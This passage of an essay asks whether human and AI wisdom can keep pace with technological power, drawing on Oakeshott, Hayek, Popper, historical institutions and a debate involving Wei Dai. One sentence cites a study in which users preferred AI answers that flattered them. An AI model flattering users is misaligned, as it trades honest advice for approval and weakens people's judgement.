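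AI companies have also hired philosophers. Amanda Askell leads work on Claude's character at Anthropic, where Carlsmith also works, and Iason Gabriel studies the ethics of AI at Google DeepMind. Much of this work is about how a company's systems should behave, not how to make them good at philosophy. Dai thinks the total effort is far too small, and says that even the philosophers best known for writing about these questions don't work on alignment full-time. He sees the difficulty of philosophy as another reason to pause AI development, and wonders why other researchers don't make the same argument. In a June 2026 interview, Forethought asked him whether AI's wisdom must lag behind its ability in coding, mathematics and science.

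Progress may not need many people. A few dozen philosophers could write and grade test questions that no model has seen, including arguments with a hidden flaw. Developers could then check whether a new system finds the flaw or defends the conclusion. Such tests would cover only mistakes that humans can detect, but developers would learn whether each generation of models was getting better at philosophy or only more fluent.

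### Losing the habit of judgement

People who rely on good advice may lose the skill they need to notice bad advice. A 2025 study examined experienced doctors at four Polish clinics who had started using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Before the clinics introduced it, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 per cent of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in only 22 per cent. The study wasn't randomised, so something else may have changed, but the doctors had used the system for only a few months.

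Moral judgement may weaken in the same way. Aristotle thought practical wisdom came from experience of particular cases, and someone who asks an AI system about every quarrel or difficult choice will get less of that experience. The loss would also be harder to notice, because a poor moral judgement may never come to light the way a missed growth eventually does.

The value of AI advice depends a lot on how people use it. A system could ask someone for their own answer first, then offer the strongest objection to it. This is closer to the discussion with a partner that made people's answers wiser in Staudinger and Baltes's study. But it takes the user more effort than reading a recommendation, and participants in Cheng's study preferred the answers that flattered them.

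Institutions could protect their judgement by practising without AI, as airline pilots practise flying without the autopilot. A ministry might ask its officials to decide one case in twenty before seeing the AI's advice, then discuss the cases where they and the AI disagreed. The officials would keep their skills, and the ministry would have a record of when the officials or the AI had been wrong.

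## Whether wisdom can be advanced on purpose

Officials who practise making decisions without AI are keeping the judgement they already have. Creating more of it on purpose is harder, and several twentieth-century thinkers doubted that anyone could. They held that nobody can turn practical wisdom into rules, that people learn only from their mistakes, and that no one can reliably identify the wise. These arguments apply to almost any plan to make people wiser, whereas Hanson attacked one plan, the long reflection.

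### Knowledge that nobody can write down

Oakeshott (1947), in *Rationalism in Politics*, argues that every skilled activity needs two kinds of knowledge. People can write down technical knowledge as rules, but practical knowledge exists only in use. A cookery book contains the technique of cooking, but nobody becomes a good cook by memorising it. Beginners acquire practical knowledge only through long contact with someone who has it. A young scientist working beside an experienced one gradually learns to sense when a technique is misleading them, though neither could say exactly how. Politics depends heavily on this kind of judgement, so a programme that taught wisdom as a set of principles would leave out most of what makes people wise.

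The British political philosopher Michael Oakeshott called people who think only technical knowledge is real "Rationalists". He traced their error partly to an exaggeration of Francis Bacon's hopes for a method of discovery so mechanical that it would put all minds "nearly on a level". *Conservatism in Britain* (1957) interprets Oakeshott as holding that practical knowledge is always particular, so no general skill will serve people equally well in every country and age. That would help explain why training in judgement transfers so poorly.

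The economist Friedrich Hayek made a related argument about whole societies in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that much of the most useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, and is scattered among millions of people. A shipping agent, for example, knows which boats are sailing half-empty this week. No central authority could collect such facts, because statistics lump together things that differ in ways that matter. The price system, which nobody designed, makes better use of them. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing why. Hayek quotes the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who thought that civilization advances by increasing the number of important things people can do without thinking about them. If Whitehead was right, a campaign to make everyone more reflective could set civilization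 back.

Both arguments count strongly against a manual of wisdom, or a central institute that gathers all relevant knowledge and issues advice. They leave room for apprenticeship, such as sending young officials to work beside experienced negotiators, and for rules that help people use what they already know. Oakeshott was more sceptical than Hayek. In a remark about Hayek quoted by FEE, an American free-market foundation, he said that "a plan to resist all planning may be better than its opposite", but that it belongs to the same style of politics.

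Oakeshott's examples weaken his case. His list of Rationalist projects includes federalism, votes for women and the Beveridge Report, the 1942 plan for British social insurance. Few people now regard votes for women as a mistake, so a reform can start from an abstract principle and still succeed. Part of good judgement can also be written down and taught, since less than an hour of training in probability made forecasters measurably more accurate.

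Hayek's argument is weakest for the dangers that matter most to differential intellectual progress. Prices reflect only costs that somebody has to pay, and nobody could collect on a bet that humanity would die out. Hayek also accepted that well-chosen experts may handle scientific knowledge best, and understanding an engineered virus depends much more on science than running a shipping business does.

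### Learning only from mistakes

In a 1940 lecture on political reform, the philosopher Karl Popper contrasted two kinds of reformer. The Utopian first decides what an ideal society would be and then tries to build it. The piecemeal reformer looks for the most urgent evils and changes one institution at a time, such as health insurance or a court of arbitration, so that a mistake does little damage and is easy to fix. *Karl Popper on rewrites* (leontrolski, 2022) recommends the lecture to programmers who want to scrap working software and start again.

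Popper preferred piecemeal reform because he thought people can learn about the world only by trial and error. An engineer can design an entire factory in advance, but only because earlier engineers made many small mistakes. Nobody has that kind of experience with rebuilding societies. A ruler who tries will cause so much inconvenience that he has to ignore most complaints, including reasonable ones. His successors may also want a different ideal, and then people's sacrifices will have been for nothing.

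This poses a difficulty for the long reflection, which is a search for ultimate aims, but less of one for Ord's first stage, because Popper recommended reducing the worst dangers.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch adds that no one can foresee the content of future knowledge, because anyone who could predict a discovery in full would already have made it. People in 1900 could not have worked out good rules for the internet. Deutsch therefore thinks it is a mistake to avoid everything not known to be safe, and would rather people got better at solving problems as they arise.

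Collier and Crawford disagree about how much this uncertainty limits people's ability to steer technology. Crawford accepts that steering is possible, but asks how anyone can know in advance which technologies will do more good than harm. He hears more people recommend steering in the abstract than work out how to do it in a particular field. Collier points to the biologist Kevin Esvelt, whose projects include security for machines that make DNA, monitoring sewage for viruses, and germ-killing ultraviolet light. None of these requires predicting which virus will cause the next pandemic.

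The larger difficulty for Popper and Deutsch is that some mistakes leave no chance to try again. Suppose a safety procedure fails 20 per cent of the time, and each failure teaches engineers enough to halve the rate. After four failures the rate falls to 1.25 per cent, but if the first failure kills everyone, nobody is left to improve the procedure.

Theory can sometimes show whether something is dangerous before anyone tries it, though it would be unwise to stake everything on one calculation. During the Second World War, some of the physicists working on the atomic bomb worried that an explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the air. They calculated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 proved them right. But in 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released the energy of 15 million tons,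 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

Biologists did better by taking precautions early and adjusting them as they learned more. In 1974 leading researchers called for a pause in certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the next year to discuss safety. The American government issued rules in 1976, six years before regulators approved the first drug made this way. Officials later relaxed the rules as experience showed most of the work was safer than feared.

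Popper's argument shows that understanding gained without trials is unreliable, but not that understanding must always come after power. This is a reason to experiment on small or reversible versions of a technology first.

### Who decides who is wise

Anyone who funds efforts to promote wisdom has to decide which people or ideas are wise. Sponsors who are not wise themselves may choose badly, and will probably be drawn to people who agree with them. A Catholic foundation and a utilitarian one could both sincerely try to promote moral wisdom and fund almost entirely different people. Hayek noticed a version of this problem when he wrote that giving power to experts merely moves the difficulty to "selecting the experts".

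If wise people are rare, even fairly good judges can end up approving mostly people who are not wise. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates for a council are wise, and the judges approve 80 per cent of the wise candidates and 30 per cent of the others. They will approve 8 wise people and 27 others, so only 23 per cent of those approved will be wise.

Plato thought philosophers should rule because they knew what was good, though Popper suspected that Plato had himself in mind. Popper (1988), *From the archives*, proposes replacing the question of who should rule with the more practical question of how people can get rid of bad rulers without violence. To do this, voters only have to notice, after some years under a government, that it has done badly, and they don't have to identify the wisest candidate. Popper admits that voters often misjudge even a government's past performance.

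The economist Joseph Schumpeter goes further in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (2006, first published in 1942). He denies that rational argument could make everyone accept a single common good, because he thinks ultimate values lie "beyond the range of mere logic". Clarkson's prize essay seems to be a counterexample, since writing it changed his life. Schumpeter could reply that Clarkson already valued liberty and opposed cruelty, and learned only how cruel the slave trade was and how badly it violated liberty. Even so, much moral disagreement may come from this kind of ignorance about the facts, and inquiry could reduce it without changing anyone's ultimate values.

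Dai adds that people adopt and defend moral positions to a large extent to gain status, and that they can't easily discuss this because admitting it would make others admire them less. He fears that no advance in philosophy or technology will fix the problem. If he is right, a public programme to promote wisdom would give people another way to compete for status, and those best at sounding wise might gain the most.

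Status can strongly affect expert judgement. In a 2022 experiment, Jürgen Huber and colleagues asked hundreds of researchers to review the same economics paper, written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known colleague. Among reviewers who saw only the little-known author's name, 65 per cent recommended rejection, compared with 48 per cent of those who saw no name and 23 per cent of those who saw only the laureate's.

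The same experiment suggests that hiding the names would partly help. Sponsors can also pay rival schools of thought to criticise one another, or reward forecasts that anyone can score. These methods don't settle whose ultimate values are right, so a sponsor who promises to make people wiser about those values should expect suspicion. Status can also support good values. According to Appiah, Britain turned against the slave trade when taking part in it became shameful.

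### Four inventions that improved collective judgement

Several inventions in history have made groups of people judge better. This suggests that people can advance wisdom deliberately, though not all of the inventors set out to make anyone wiser.

| Invention | Did someone design it? | How long did it take to spread? | Did it come before the power it served? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-entry accounts | Merchants developed it gradually | Several centuries | After long-distance trade, before giant companies |
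| Written constitutions with separated powers | Yes, from older parts | More than a century | Before most of the powers of modern states |
| Peer review | Partly | About three centuries | After modern science began |
| Randomised trials | Yes | About 40 years, in medicine | After many drugs, before most of today's |

In double-entry accounts, a merchant records every transaction twice. If he buys wool for 100 ducats, he adds 100 to his wool account and subtracts 100 from his cash. If a clerk mistakenly writes 10 in one place, the books won't balance. Italian merchants were using the method by about 1300, and the mathematician Luca Pacioli published the first printed explanation in 1494. The method grew out of practice, as Oakeshott would expect, but his book then helped teach it to strangers. Double-entry exposes mistakes better than fraud, since a dishonest merchant can invent both entries.

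Delegates wrote the American constitution in less than four months in 1787. They divided power between a president, a congress and courts so that each could restrain the others. They could draw on Montesquieu's account of English government and on the constitutions their own states had tried since 1776. Popper, too, says that many written constitutions were modelled more or less on the British Parliament, whose powers had grown out of experience. Countries could copy a constitution's text more easily than the habits that made it work. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimated in 2009 that national constitutions have lasted only about 19 years on average.

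An institution that predates a new technology can still be too slow to control it. The separation of powers was in place long before nuclear weapons, but it doesn't restrain their use well. The American constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, yet the president alone can order a nuclear launch, because a missile attack would leave no time for Congress to debate.

Peer review, in which other specialists assess a paper before a journal publishes it, has a more doubtful record. The first editor of the Royal Society's journal, which began in 1665, mostly relied on his own judgement. The society began using written referees' reports in the 1830s, and *Nature* did not require outside review of every paper until 1973. By then physicists had developed relativity, quantum mechanics and the atomic bomb. In a 1998 experiment, editors at the *British Medical Journal* added eight weaknesses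 to a paper and sent it to reviewers, who each found about two on average.

Randomised trials are the best example of a deliberate improvement. The statistician Ronald Fisher worked out their logic in the 1920s for crop experiments. If chance decides which plots get a fertiliser, the experimenter's hopes can't affect the choice. Austin Bradford Hill applied the idea to streptomycin, a new drug for tuberculosis, in a trial published in 1948. Within six months, 4 of the 55 patients who received the drug had died, compared with 14 of the 52 who did not. In 1962 an American law required drug companies to provide evidence from well-controlled studies.

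The method can correct an entire profession. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, reasonably expecting them to save lives. A large trial found that 63 of 755 patients on two of these drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. An ordinary doctor who followed the trial's results would have done better than a brilliant one who trusted experience. This comes close to Bacon's hope that a method could make people of different abilities reason about equally well, which Oakeshott thought illusory. Deciding what is worth testing still takes practical judgement.

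Trials also show how wisdom can get ahead of power in a limited way. Fisher developed his method before chemists invented the drugs of the 1980s, yet it could be used to test them. But trials don't help with dangers that people can't safely test on a small scale first.

These four inventions are well known because they succeeded, so they don't show how often such attempts work. All four help people find errors, and none required anyone to certify who was wise.

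### Two projects that fell short

Alfred Korzybski, a Polish engineer who had served in the First World War, had almost the same motive as today's supporters of differential intellectual progress. In *Manhood of Humanity* (1921), he argued that technology was advancing much faster than ethics and politics, and that this caused wars and revolutions. He presented his remedy, general semantics, in *Science and Sanity* (1933). He thought people reason badly because they confuse words with things, and he taught exercises to prevent this, such as attaching dates to names as a reminder that people change.

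Korzybski founded an institute for general semantics in 1938, and a popular book on his ideas sold very well in the 1940s. His best-known saying, that a map is not the territory, is still good advice. But general semantics never became a normal part of education, and there is little evidence that its students made fewer serious errors. Korzybski had no check comparable to a bookkeeper's trial balance or an experiment's control group, so neither he nor his critics could easily tell which exercises worked.

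Scientific socialism had far more influence and did far more damage. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels believed they had found laws of history that would let people replace the market with conscious planning. Marx generally expected revolution to come first in advanced industrial countries. When it came in Russia instead, his followers adjusted the theory. Popper complained that they did this so often that no event could count against it. Governments that called themselves Marxist also punished people who reported failure, including Soviet statisticians in 1937.

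The two cases support different sceptics. Scientific socialism fits Popper's account of Utopian planning. It also fits Hayek's, because its planners lacked the knowledge that prices would have given them. General semantics supports Oakeshott, because Korzybski tried to teach judgement as a technique. Neither case shows that a modest project with a good test of its own results would fail.

### What philosophical competence has achieved

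In an online exchange in 2025–26, a critic asked Dai for a detailed account of what has gone best in the world and how "metaphilosophical competence" contributed. Without one, the critic found it hard to trust metaphilosophy or even to know what it was. Dai replied that he would separate metaphilosophy from philosophical competence, and answered for the second. He found really good examples hard to think of, which he put down to humans being very bad at both philosophy and strategic reasoning. He offered five:

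- game theory about nuclear deterrence, which he thinks has helped to prevent large-scale war;
- economics, which has supported property rights, markets and rules against monopoly and pollution;
- analytic philosophy, which has asked important questions and set out the plausible answers;
- movements that take moral uncertainty seriously and recognised the importance of AI safety;
- MIRI's willingness to change its strategy in response to arguments, though too slowly.

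Economics is the strongest example. Economists proposed tradable pollution permits in the 1960s, and the United States adopted them in 1990 to cut the sulphur dioxide that causes acid rain. By then, power stations had been polluting the air for decades. Deterrence is a less certain example because luck may explain much of the peace, and the hotline between Washington and Moscow opened eighteen years after the first atomic bombs. The examples involving AI safety are too recent to judge. People who took AI's dangers seriously also helped to found OpenAI and Anthropic, and have so far sped up the technology as well as studied its risks.

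The critic thought good outcomes owed more to virtues such as curiosity, and planned to write a similar account of what virtues had achieved. Dai answered that curiosity had driven AI research until commercial motives took over, and so had helped create the danger. He accepted that virtues probably worked better when the world changed slowly and people could refine them after each mistake, but doubted that they could supply a good strategy at the first attempt in a fast-changing world. The critic replied that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thought, and that the field abandoned this aim to pursue measurable results, but conceded that such explanations are easy to invent afterwards.

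Others in a related discussion argued about how much to attempt. One thought metaphilosophy should aim for far less than solving every problem, and worried that people would use an impossible standard to justify policies with large downsides, such as pausing AI. Another wanted at least one person to work on metaphilosophy full-time as a hedge, because if people's usual ways of judging plans are badly mistaken, they can't rely on them to find out.
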